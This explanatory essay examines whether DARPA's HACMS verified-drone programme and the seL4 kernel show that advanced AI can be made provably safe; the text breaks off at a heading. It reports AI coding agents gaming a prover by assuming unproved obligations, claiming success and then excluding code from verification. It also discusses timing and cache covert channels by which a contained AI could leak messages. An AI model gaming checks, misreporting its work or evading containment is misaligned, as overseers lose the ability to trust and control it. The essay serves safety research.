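# Limits of the DARPA HACMS analogy for verifying advanced AI systems

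## What HACMS proved and why it is cited for AI safety

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and a full-sized helicopter, and used mathematical proof to rule out many of the programming errors that hackers exploit. Professional attackers found serious weaknesses in every original vehicle but had far less success against the rebuilt ones. Some advocates of provably safe AI now cite this result as evidence that engineers can make powerful AI systems safe in a similar way. How well the result supports that inference depends on which properties the teams proved, and for which pieces of software.

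### Formal verification and the seL4 kernel

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. The proof covers every input, including inputs no tester would think to try, whereas testing looks for wrong results on only a sample.

The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. The implementation is the code that runs, and the proof shows that it meets the specification. For a single routine, the theorem often takes the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. For a routine that divides whole numbers, P might be that the divisor is not zero, and Q that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the number divided. The theorem does not cover calls with a zero divisor.

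The most important example for HACMS is seL4, an operating-system microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and controls which programs can access which memory and devices; a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 consists of about 10,000 lines of C and that its correctness proof takes about 480,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Designing and coding the kernel took two person-years, the proof took eleven more, and the proof tools took another nine. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) still treats seL4 as the benchmark for verified systems software.

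*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that the central theorem is that the kernel's formal specification predicts every behaviour of the C code. The seL4 team then proved that no component running on a suitably configured kernel can gain more authority than a fixed access policy gives it, alter data the policy does not let it alter, or learn about another component without permission. Together, these security theorems establish isolation, which means that one component can affect another only through channels the designer has explicitly allowed. The secrecy theorem does not cover timing channels, through which a program infers secrets from how long an operation takes.

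All such theorems rest on assumptions that can be wrong. Bugs have been found even in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers after feeding them randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the compiler's model of the hardware. About six CPU-years of testing found no bugs in the part that the proof did cover.

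The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. Verification can shrink it. For instance, the seL4 team proved that the binary code preserves the meaning of the C source, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. In a real vehicle, though, the base includes much more than the kernel.

### How the programme tested its vehicles

Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme for DARPA, write that each team worked on two vehicles, one open to all the researchers and one restricted. The air team had a commercially available quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The programme had three 18-month phases. At the end of each, a red team of professional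 attackers hired to test security had six weeks with the vehicles, the source code and all the design documents.

The rules gave the attackers an advantage in knowledge but limited their methods. They had no physical access, the programme assumed the hardware was correct, and jamming the radio link did not count as a break-in. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the engineers also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one that would crash the aircraft. The requirements therefore covered who gave a command but not whether it was wise.

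The red team easily compromised the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to Cofer and colleagues, the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. The team could then have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

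In Phase 1 the air team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, much of it in Ivory, a restricted programming language whose compiler produces C code without memory errors. They then proved three properties of the system:

- The quadcopter is memory safe, which defeats the many attacks that work by making a program read or write outside its allotted memory.
- It drops any message that lacks authentication or has the wrong form.
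- Any authentic, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft will eventually cause the motor controller to act on it.

The last property does not cover messages that never arrive, so a jammer can still cut off the ground station. After six weeks, the red team had found no way to break in, and a penetration tester at DARPA said the drone was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

Few owners of real systems can rewrite them so thoroughly, and in Phase 2 the air team deliberately put unverified software on board. The team added a second computer to the quadcopter, which ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other held Linux, a camera application and its drivers. The red team received root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition. In six weeks, they did not break out of the partition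 or disrupt the vehicle's operation. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but every function needed for flight kept working.

The helicopter flew under live attack in February 2017, from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona. Klein and colleagues report that a safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls. One attack came from a compromised USB device of the kind that maintenance staff plug in. Another used the camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

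### What HACMS left unproved

Klein and colleagues write that their tools "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security". The theorems covered the kernel, its configuration and some of the generated communication code. The case for the security of the whole aircraft was an informal argument from those theorems, and for the quadcopter it assumed that the cryptography component was correct. The method also works only for properties that the architecture enforces by itself.

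Some of the "high-assurance" code was not fully verified. Ivory protected against crashes and memory errors, but further proof was needed to show that a component did the right thing. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues judged this acceptable because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

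The red team published its own conclusions in Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017). It found an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but also found that vulnerabilities remained when the programme ended. The public document groups these vulnerabilities by type and leaves the details to separate assessment reports on the vehicles.

Some weaknesses were in the specification, where the formal statement did not match what the engineers intuitively wanted. An aircraft violated its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area, and the red team could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the engineers had modelled its braking poorly. (The braking case is arguably equally a false assumption about the physical vehicle.) Others were in communications security, much of which the programme had put out of scope early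 on. The rest came from misuse of the tools, because engineers without expertise in formal methods could believe they were getting guarantees that the tools did not give.

Draper Laboratory reports that a geofence failed but does not name the aircraft. Fisher and colleagues describe the helicopter's geofencing software as proved functionally correct. The two statements may concern different aircraft, but both could be true of the same one, because correct code enforces whatever fence the specification describes. According to the final assessment quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team found no memory corruption, faulty arithmetic or breach of isolation in the formally verified components. The known flaws were outside what the proofs covered.

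### How advocates of provably safe AI use the result

While HACMS was still running, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) cited it and seL4 in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a sign of progress in verification. They concluded that it should be possible to build AI systems on verified foundations and to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves. The main difference, in their view, is that an ordinary program has to be correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on, whereas an AI system, especially a robot, acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows.

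*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a far more ambitious proposal, that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Tamper-resistant chips would check the proof before running a program or, in a drone or a DNA synthesiser, before carrying out an action. Humans would keep charge of the specifications, with AI assistance. AI would write the code and the proofs, but never the proof checker. The scheme depends on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find, and the checker for one established proof system is about 300 lines of Python. Even an untrustworthy AI could search for the proofs, because a sound checker would not accept a proof of a false theorem.

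seL4 enters this argument as a precedent. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that humans produced it "with gargantuan effort" and count on AI to do such work quickly and at scale. They do not expect the deployed code to be a neural network as a rule, since the inner workings of language models look too messy for easy verification. AI would discover the algorithms, and either the same AI or a second one, examining the trained network from inside, would turn them into conventional code that a verifier can handle.

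*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave a family of such proposals a common form, Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI), which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a proof of safety or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale of eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for humans to read. Red-teaming and standard test suites rank low, and only the top three levels give the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

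One common arrangement puts the verifier in a gatekeeper, a small verified program that lets an AI's output take effect only if it passes a check. This works even with an inexact world model, as long as the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. Anything proved safe in the model is then safe in reality. For example, if a model allows any temperature below 50 degrees and the real temperature stays in that range, a proof that covers the whole range also covers the real temperature.

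Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the GSAI paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that HACMS showed it is feasible to use formal methods to eliminate "all exploitable bugs". Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, made the weaker claim that systems built in this way "would not have many of the kinds of bugs that hackers currently exploit". Their claim covered only implementation errors, not problems such as weak passwords and side channels, and they stressed that the results apply only if the assumptions hold. Ammann's claim about "all" exploitable bugs is also hard to reconcile with the red team's final report.

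The stronger reading has some official backing. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* suggests that a proof of what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it", although a later passage refers only to "virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities". Ammann makes the claim in a passage about securing software, and in the same essay calls chatbots a poor fit for GSAI and disclaims any promise of complete safety.

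### Three inferences from one result

HACMS can serve as evidence for three separate conclusions, and a reader does well to ask which of them a given writer is drawing.

The most modest claim is that engineers can build verified infrastructure, such as kernels and the software that handles messages and access rights. The evidence for this is direct, because the HACMS aircraft flew with it. Such infrastructure would be worth having for AI safety even if nobody proved anything about an AI, since it could protect powerful models from theft and power grids from attack. The long-standing objection was cost, and that objection is weakening. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that with AI doing the work, machine verification has become economical and even essential to productivity. It also cautions that although AI has made proofs cheaper to produce, it has not by itself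 made them easier to trust.

A further conclusion drawn from HACMS is that verified software can contain a component nobody trusts. Phase 2 is good evidence for this, because a red team with root access is a fair stand-in for a hostile program. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The method leaves the AI unverified and proves properties of the software layer between the agent and the outside world. The proof allows the AI to output any value, so the guarantee does not depend on the AI behaving well. However, containment does not stop a component from sending false data through a permitted channel. Klein and colleagues point out that attackers who controlled the helicopter's camera partition in HACMS could still do this, so the mission software had to check the data it received.

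HACMS provides no precedent for proving an AI's own behaviour safe, the boldest conclusion drawn from it. The quadcopter's camera application, the component closest to perception, ran in the untrusted partition, and the teams proved nothing about whether it recognised objects correctly. Research towards proving AI behaviour safe has nonetheless become respectable enough for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) to list "guaranteed safety by design".

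How far these conclusions apply to a particular AI system depends on whether anyone can write the safety property in a formal language, whether the proof's assumptions about hardware, sensors and surroundings hold where the system operates, and whether the proof covers the neural network or only the software around it.

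## Whether the safety property can be written down

A prover can work only with terms that a computer can evaluate. The HACMS message rule consists entirely of such terms. In logical notation, a simplified version of it is:

∀m: ActedOn(m) → Authentic(m) ∧ WellFormed(m)

One safety property for the aircraft is that it acts on a message m only if m is authentic and well-formed. A programmer can define each predicate in code. ActedOn(m) is true when the software hands m to the flight controller, which happens at a known point in the program. Authentic(m) is true when the cryptographic tag that arrived with the message matches the one the program computes from the message and a secret key. WellFormed(m) is true when a parser accepts the message because its length, command number and fields fit the protocol. These definitions refer only to bits inside the aircraft's computer, so the proof doesn't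 depend on the weather or the operator's intentions.

Even here the formula differs slightly from the intuition. A drone that ignored every message would satisfy the formula, so the HACMS team excluded that case by separately proving that authentic, well-formed messages eventually reach the motor controller. Authentic(m) also means only that the sender had the key, so a message from someone who stole the key would count as authentic.

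Now take "the AI agent causes no harm":

∀a: Performed(a) → ¬∃h: Harm(h) ∧ Causes(a, h)

Performed(a) is easy to define, because the software around the agent can log every command it issues. The definition fails at Harm(h). Deleting a file is harmful if the owner wanted to keep it and helpful if the owner asked for the deletion, and the bits on the disk are the same in both cases. A programmer would also have to settle whose interests count, over what period, and compared with what alternative. Causes(a, h) requires predicting everything that follows from an action, including what other people do next. To prove that a network request damages no other computer, the programmer would have to know the flaws in all the software it might reach, including flaws nobody has found. If the programmer replaced Harm with something computable, such as a trained classifier's score, the theorem would be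 about that score instead of harm.

"The agent never writes outside this directory" is much easier:

∀w: Write(w) → Target(w) ∈ Subtree(D)

Here D is the permitted directory. The operating system handles every write, so it can check each one. The definitions need some care, since Target must follow links that point elsewhere and Write must include deletions and renaming, but these are ordinary engineering problems. The property guarantees little, because the agent could still destroy everything inside the directory, leave a malicious script there for someone to run, or send private data over the network. Engineers could add a rule against each of these, and a long list of such rules would be worth having. But they could not prove that the list rules out all harm without a definition of harm, which they still lack.

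### A gap in the HACMS rule

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that an authentic, well-formed command can still endanger a drone. They call the malicious use of such commands a stealthy attack. The attacker might be a disgruntled employee or a hacker who has taken over the ground station. One of their examples is a command to open the parachute while the aircraft is climbing. In another, the autopilot accepted any value within a fixed range for a flight-control setting, but some of those values could make the drone crash when combined with certain other settings.

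Earlier researchers had demonstrated these attacks on PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, but not on a HACMS vehicle. The case against HACMS is therefore an inference. It is sound because the programme's engineers had chosen to treat every command from an authorised user as legitimate, a rule that would let such commands through.

As a remedy, Amorim and colleagues keep the seL4 isolation and add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each command before the autopilot receives it. The monitor compares a new setting with the current values of related settings, and checks the altitude and climb before it lets a parachute command through. Isolation is still necessary, because an attacker who controlled the network drivers could otherwise send commands around the monitor. In effect the rule gains another condition:

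ActedOn(m) → Authentic(m) ∧ WellFormed(m) ∧ Safe(m, s)

where s is the state of the aircraft at that moment. Somebody has to write Safe. For the flight-control setting, Amorim and colleagues suggest a formula whose weights engineers would find by fuzzing, which means trying a great many combinations of values automatically.

The monitor detected all three kinds of attack in the study. Compared with an ordinary Linux setup, the full architecture added about 0.6 milliseconds per message for ArduPilot and about 6 for PX4. However, the whole evaluation took place in a simulator and used only attacks that the constraints had been written to catch, so it provides no evidence about unanticipated attacks. The constraints themselves are also imperfect. Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled pilot might break the parachute rule on purpose, to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

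### Which step is the hard one

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two "really hard". They did not claim to know how to specify "Don't harm humans", but argued that easier properties, especially in cybersecurity, could bring large gains in the meantime.

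Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, places the difficulty in modelling and specification, and expects AI to help mainly with the later step of proof. One example is a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. The developers cannot know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they cannot tell whose beliefs to model. It is also unclear what they should forbid, since a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

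Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes four levels in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. The talk warns of a substantial gap between each level and the next. A correctness proof closes only the gap between specification and implementation. The geofence that failed in HACMS is a good example of the gap between the properties people want and the specification.

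The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, quoted by Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, goes further: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". In an open world, things can happen that nobody has listed, and he argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. This is a strong objection to any theorem about harm in general, but a much weaker one to the directory rule, which mentions nothing outside the computer.

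*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by the formal-methods company Galois, helps explain why HACMS did not run into this problem more often. Useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple, stable and agreed on by the people involved, with a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, and they are also the well-known successes of formal verification. The essay calls them "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". HACMS did its strongest proofs on a microkernel and on message handling, which are both in that niche.

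The PDF file format is hard to specify, even though it has a published standard. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it for DARPA. PDF readers try to repair faulty files, and each does so differently, so nobody could say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. The finished specification described neither what real PDF readers do nor what they ought to do. If people cannot agree on what counts as a valid document, a formal definition of harm looks very far off. The range of systems that can be specified can grow, though. The essay notes that even microkernels became easy to specify only after half a century of work on the methods.

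### The DNA-synthesis dispute

The best-known dispute over a specification in this debate is about DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design and release a virus, and argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop them at every stage. A biochemical design AI would proceed only with designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

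On a literal reading, somebody has to define SafeForHumans(s) for any DNA sequence s. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict the effect of a new virus is to simulate it together with a whole human body over a period of years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A proof of this property would guarantee exactly what people want from such a machine, but nobody can currently define the property well enough to state the theorem.

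Omohundro replied, in a comment under Ammann's essay, that the paper had not proposed to work out automatically which sequences are safe. It assumed a whitelist, drawn up for example by a biosafety board, and the machine would refuse everything else. With L as the list, the property becomes:

∀s: Synthesised(s) → s ∈ L

A whitelist is as easy to define as the message rule, and engineers could plausibly prove that a machine's software enforces it. The machine would then make only sequences the board has approved. Whether those sequences are harmless would depend entirely on the board's judgement, and laboratories that need new ones would have to wait for approval. The whitelist seems a sensible precaution, but the original wording does not seem to describe one. It applied the phrase "provably safe for humans" to designs produced by an AI, and a new design would not be on the list.

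A commenter on Dickson's post pointed to another narrow version, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and attributed it to the GSAI paper. That property is also easy to define, but it protects only against pathogens somebody has already listed, while much of the worry about AI concerns new ones.

Ammann proposes a test that would cover new sequences without simulating a body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so the verifier would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and model whether each pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the sequence passes. The test is deliberately too strict and would also block some useful gene therapies.

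If the model of the proteins is right, the guarantee is that the virus cannot enter human cells in the way modelled. That would be a real improvement on a fixed list, but still well short of "safe for humans", because it leaves out poisons, crop diseases and a case Dickson raises, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert DNA directly into a cell. Ammann presents the idea as an illustration and accepts that it is too hard for current methods.

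Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and complained in the comments that advocates describe GSAI as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for powerful AI in general when discussing its importance. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the two claims often come from different people. The complaint is fair in the DNA case, where nobody could define the property that sounded most reassuring.

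### Forbidden states in one context

Advocates generally reply that nobody has to define harm. Ammann proposes to specify, for one particular use, which states the system must never enter. Engineers can state the task separately, as a set of goal states. Control theorists call the result a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal state without ever entering a forbidden one. For an AI that manages an electricity grid, the forbidden states might include every state in which a line carries more current than its rating allows.

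This works best where engineers already agree on the limits, and Ammann's examples include grids and supply chains. The weak point is deciding where the context ends. *How to solve secure program synthesis*, a forum post, considers specifying only the critical parts of a program, such as the code that handles credit-card data, and leaving other parts, such as the interface, to an AI. But it concedes that anything can turn out to be a security issue, even interface design. Whoever draws the boundary is assuming where danger can come from, and the proof does not check that assumption.

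Ammann also argues that a written specification is at least open to audit, since outsiders can read it and object. This is harder with methods that train a model on a list of principles, because nobody knows exactly how the principles affect its behaviour. Ammann accepts that openness to audit does not by itself close the gap between intention and specification. He also proposes using narrow AI systems to find surprising consequences of a draft, or cases in which it permits something its writers would reject.

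### What cheap proofs change

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major open theorems, so the forecast that AI would take over much of the work of proof has held up well. It is holding up for software too. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) gave language models formal specifications in the proof language Lean and asked for code with a proof of correctness. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of 423 specifications, with up to 50 calls to the model for each. The benchmark supplied all the specifications. Mathematicians likewise agreed on what the famous open theorems say long before anyone proved them, but most software has no agreed statement of what must be proved.

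In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a study closer to real engineering, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software, including encryption routines and programs for secure network connections, in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The agents also wrote each routine's contract (its formal specification) and the proof steps. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. GNATprove, a verification tool, determined whether the code met its contracts. The code also went through weaker checks: tests with published correct answers, trials against independently written programs, and measurements of whether running time leaked secrets.

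The collection contained 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that GNATprove has to prove. GNATprove proved them all. About a tenth of the obligations belong to one component that a human wrote. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates from this that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but stresses that it is a single, illustrative comparison.

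The total gives little information about how much each proof covers. For some of the simpler encryption routines, the agents proved that the code computes the right function. For the network protocols and all the schemes meant to resist quantum computers, they proved only that the code is free of run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array.

Several defects got past the prover:

- In FrodoKEM, a routine always packed two bits into each number. That is right for the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.
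- In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The two sides appeared to connect normally, and the fault emerged only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

The proofs were valid in both cases, but nobody had specified the property that the code violated, so the prover did not check it.

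The agents also took shortcuts. In an early version, one of them could not prove certain obligations, so it instructed the tool to assume they were true and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from verification. Some code legitimately needs exclusions, so Philipp could not ban them entirely, and this part of the defence still depends on human review. This shows on a small scale that a gap in a specification matters more when the system producing the code is looking for the easiest way to pass.

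### When AI writes the specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why using AI to write better specifications is harder to automate than proof. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but only the user can finally judge whether a specification captures what they meant. A computer can still compare the specification with examples. The specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output, and complete to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered outputs.

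Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". An automated check then showed that a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because it did not require the result to include the common elements.

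Errors like this are common even in specifications that experts have approved. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The same agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the entries. In 2024, Dickson saw little evidence that AI could help with specification. There is now a good deal of evidence that it can help on small, self-contained problems. The audit also supports Ammann's hope that AI can find holes in specifications that humans have overlooked.

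*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that agents do worse as programming problems become more difficult, and that they often fail to repeat a success. Some of their specifications accept wrong answers, so a prover could certify incorrect code. For larger systems, *Specula* (2026) found that agents cannot reliably choose how much detail to model. With well-known protocols, they often model the textbook rules even where the real system deliberately departs from them. Developers of these tools no longer treat a successful proof as sufficient. *SpecAgent* (2026), for instance, sends each verified specification to a second AI agent, which looks for missing requirements and trivially weak contracts.

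Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish their standards in machine-readable form, so that the prover can compare code with the standard directly. This would have caught both the FrodoKEM error and the swapped SSH fields, because the standards already specify the correct behavior. There is no such standard to translate into machine-readable form for the requirement that an AI agent cause no harm.

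## Whether the proof's assumptions about hardware, sensors and surroundings hold

Even if engineers have written the right specification and a computer has checked the proof, the theorem shows only that the property holds if certain assumptions about the hardware, sensors and surroundings are true. Engineers have to establish those assumptions by other means, such as testing and inspection.

### What HACMS assumed, and why

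Fisher and colleagues explain that the programme ignored physical attacks because they take far more resources to carry out on a large scale than remote attacks, which can use one flaw against many vehicles at once over a wide area. The programme assumed correct hardware simply to limit its scope. For the quadcopter, Klein and colleagues also assumed that nobody could guess the cryptographic key and that attackers would not jam or flood the radio link.

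These were sensible choices for remote attacks on a drone. The attacker is on the ground with a transmitter and cannot touch the processor. Cryptographers have studied the standard ciphers for decades. No software can get a message through a jammed channel, but engineers can program a drone to land or fly home if it loses contact.

The assumption about physical access changes most with advanced AI. The company that runs a model usually controls the computers it runs on. If two rival states agree to limit AI training, the party with the most reason to cheat holds the machines and can take as long as it likes to open them up.

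The assumption that the hardware is correct is doubtful for a different reason. A program running on a chip can use it in ways that a distant attacker with a radio cannot. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, including rows it has no permission to change. A verified kernel doesn't prevent this, because its proof relies on memory changing only when something writes to it. HACMS let the red team run its own code on board, but still assumed that the hardware was correct.

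Strong cryptography is a safer assumption. The ciphers in common use have withstood extensive testing, but nobody has proved them secure, and an AI that can prove famous open theorems might find weaknesses that human cryptographers have missed.

A shutdown command might never reach an AI system, just as a jammed signal never reaches its receiver. A proof that the system obeys every authentic command to stop would not help in that case. Engineers could instead design the system to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run, so that jamming would cause a shutdown.

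AI also makes it less safe to assume that attackers will overlook obscure flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five multi-step attacks that an unreleased model devised against widely used software, including browsers and operating systems.

### What seL4's proofs assume today

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list for the kernel. The main items are:

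- The kernel's hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved, which means that somebody has to verify their drivers too.
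- For the secrecy theorem only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The Foundation acknowledges that the assumption about leaks is false. The secrecy theorem is still valid, but it applies only to the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

The Foundation argues that "assumptions are not limitations or problems" because engineers can check a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is an advantage, but a list of assumptions can be incomplete. The Foundation admits that in the part of the proof about how the kernel accesses its own memory, no computer has checked that the list of conditions is complete, so users have to trust the team on that.

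In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification effort, completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors, under the same assumptions. It has also started verifying system initialisation, in which the first program to run after the kernel boots sets up the other components. The proofs still assume that the kernel's own start-up code is correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a formal model of the address-translation buffer. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that verification for multicore processors was still in progress as of July 2026. This gap matters for AI because it runs on servers with many cores.

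### Timing channels

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that two programs can communicate through a processor's cache even if they share no memory. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Both programs access only memory they are allowed to use, but one can push the other's data out of the cache by choosing which of its own data to load. The other program then times its own reads, and a slow read can stand for a 1 and a fast read for a 0.

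Timing leaks were a minor concern for control of the HACMS aircraft, because they do not let an attacker alter anything directly (although a leaked key might). They are more serious for a contained AI, since containment is largely meant to control what gets out. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests accepting an answer from an AI only with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer would be. The AI could then choose only whether to give the answer, which conveys at most one bit, so it could not hide a message in its choice of solution. A commenter pointed out that the AI might still convey information by answering some questions faster than others.

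The remedy for leaks through cache timing is called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. Whenever it switches programs, it also wipes the state they share inside the processor core and waits until a fixed time before starting the next one. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested in earlier research lacked some of the instructions this requires, so software could not close every timing channel. An experimental RISC-V platform, developed with ETH Zürich, now has the missing instructions.

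The time protection proof for seL4 is unfinished. The original plan was to record every memory address the kernel accesses. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison reported that this recording had caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, on top of those the team had already fixed.

### Where the failures occur

The bugs that random testing found in the CompCert compiler were outside its proof. A more recent case, from 2026, involves lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

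decompress(compress(data)) = data

The author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems and documentation and set an AI agent to attack the code. In more than 105 million automated trials, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. When a program asks for an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping and reserves the total. On a 64-bit machine such sums wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes the total is

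(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads data into them as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. A malformed 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean up to that time. The agent also crashed the unverified part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers.

seL4 has a similar record. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a flaw that could crash the kernel, but only in x86 configurations that have no proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, and the proof's model leaves out most cache behaviour. For version 17.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and Anthropic had reported a number of the problems they fixed.

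None of these reports describes a false theorem. They are good evidence that verification works where people apply it, and that a capable attacker will concentrate on whatever the verification does not cover.

### A geofence with a faulty sensor

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A vehicle must stay within 1,000 m of its base. Its position sensor can be wrong by up to 20 m, so the engineers program it to stop at a measured distance of 980 m and prove that the code always does so. (Assume that it stops instantly.) The argument for safety is:

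measured distance ≤ 980 m, and error ≤ 20 m, so true distance ≤ 1,000 m

The proof about the code establishes only that the measured distance stays within 980 m. The limit on the sensor's error comes from its data sheet or from field tests. If the sensor reads 50 m too low, the vehicle can be at 1,030 m when the measured distance is 980 m, even if the code is correct.

A wider margin would help against ordinary faults, but much less against an attacker who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, because the attacker may be able to choose the size of the error.

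The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let A mean that all the assumptions hold. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(not A) + P(harm | A)

The probability of harm is at most the probability that some assumption is false plus the probability of harm when all the assumptions hold. A perfect proof that rules out the harm reduces the second probability to zero but doesn't change the first. With five assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. If they fail independently, it is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵).

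This is an upper limit, since a false assumption does not always lead to harm. Reducing P(harm | A) is also well worth doing, since the red team easily compromised the original HACMS vehicles. But the bound is only as reliable as the 99% figures, which are hard to justify against an adversary who is looking for the weakest assumption.

### The Mars lander

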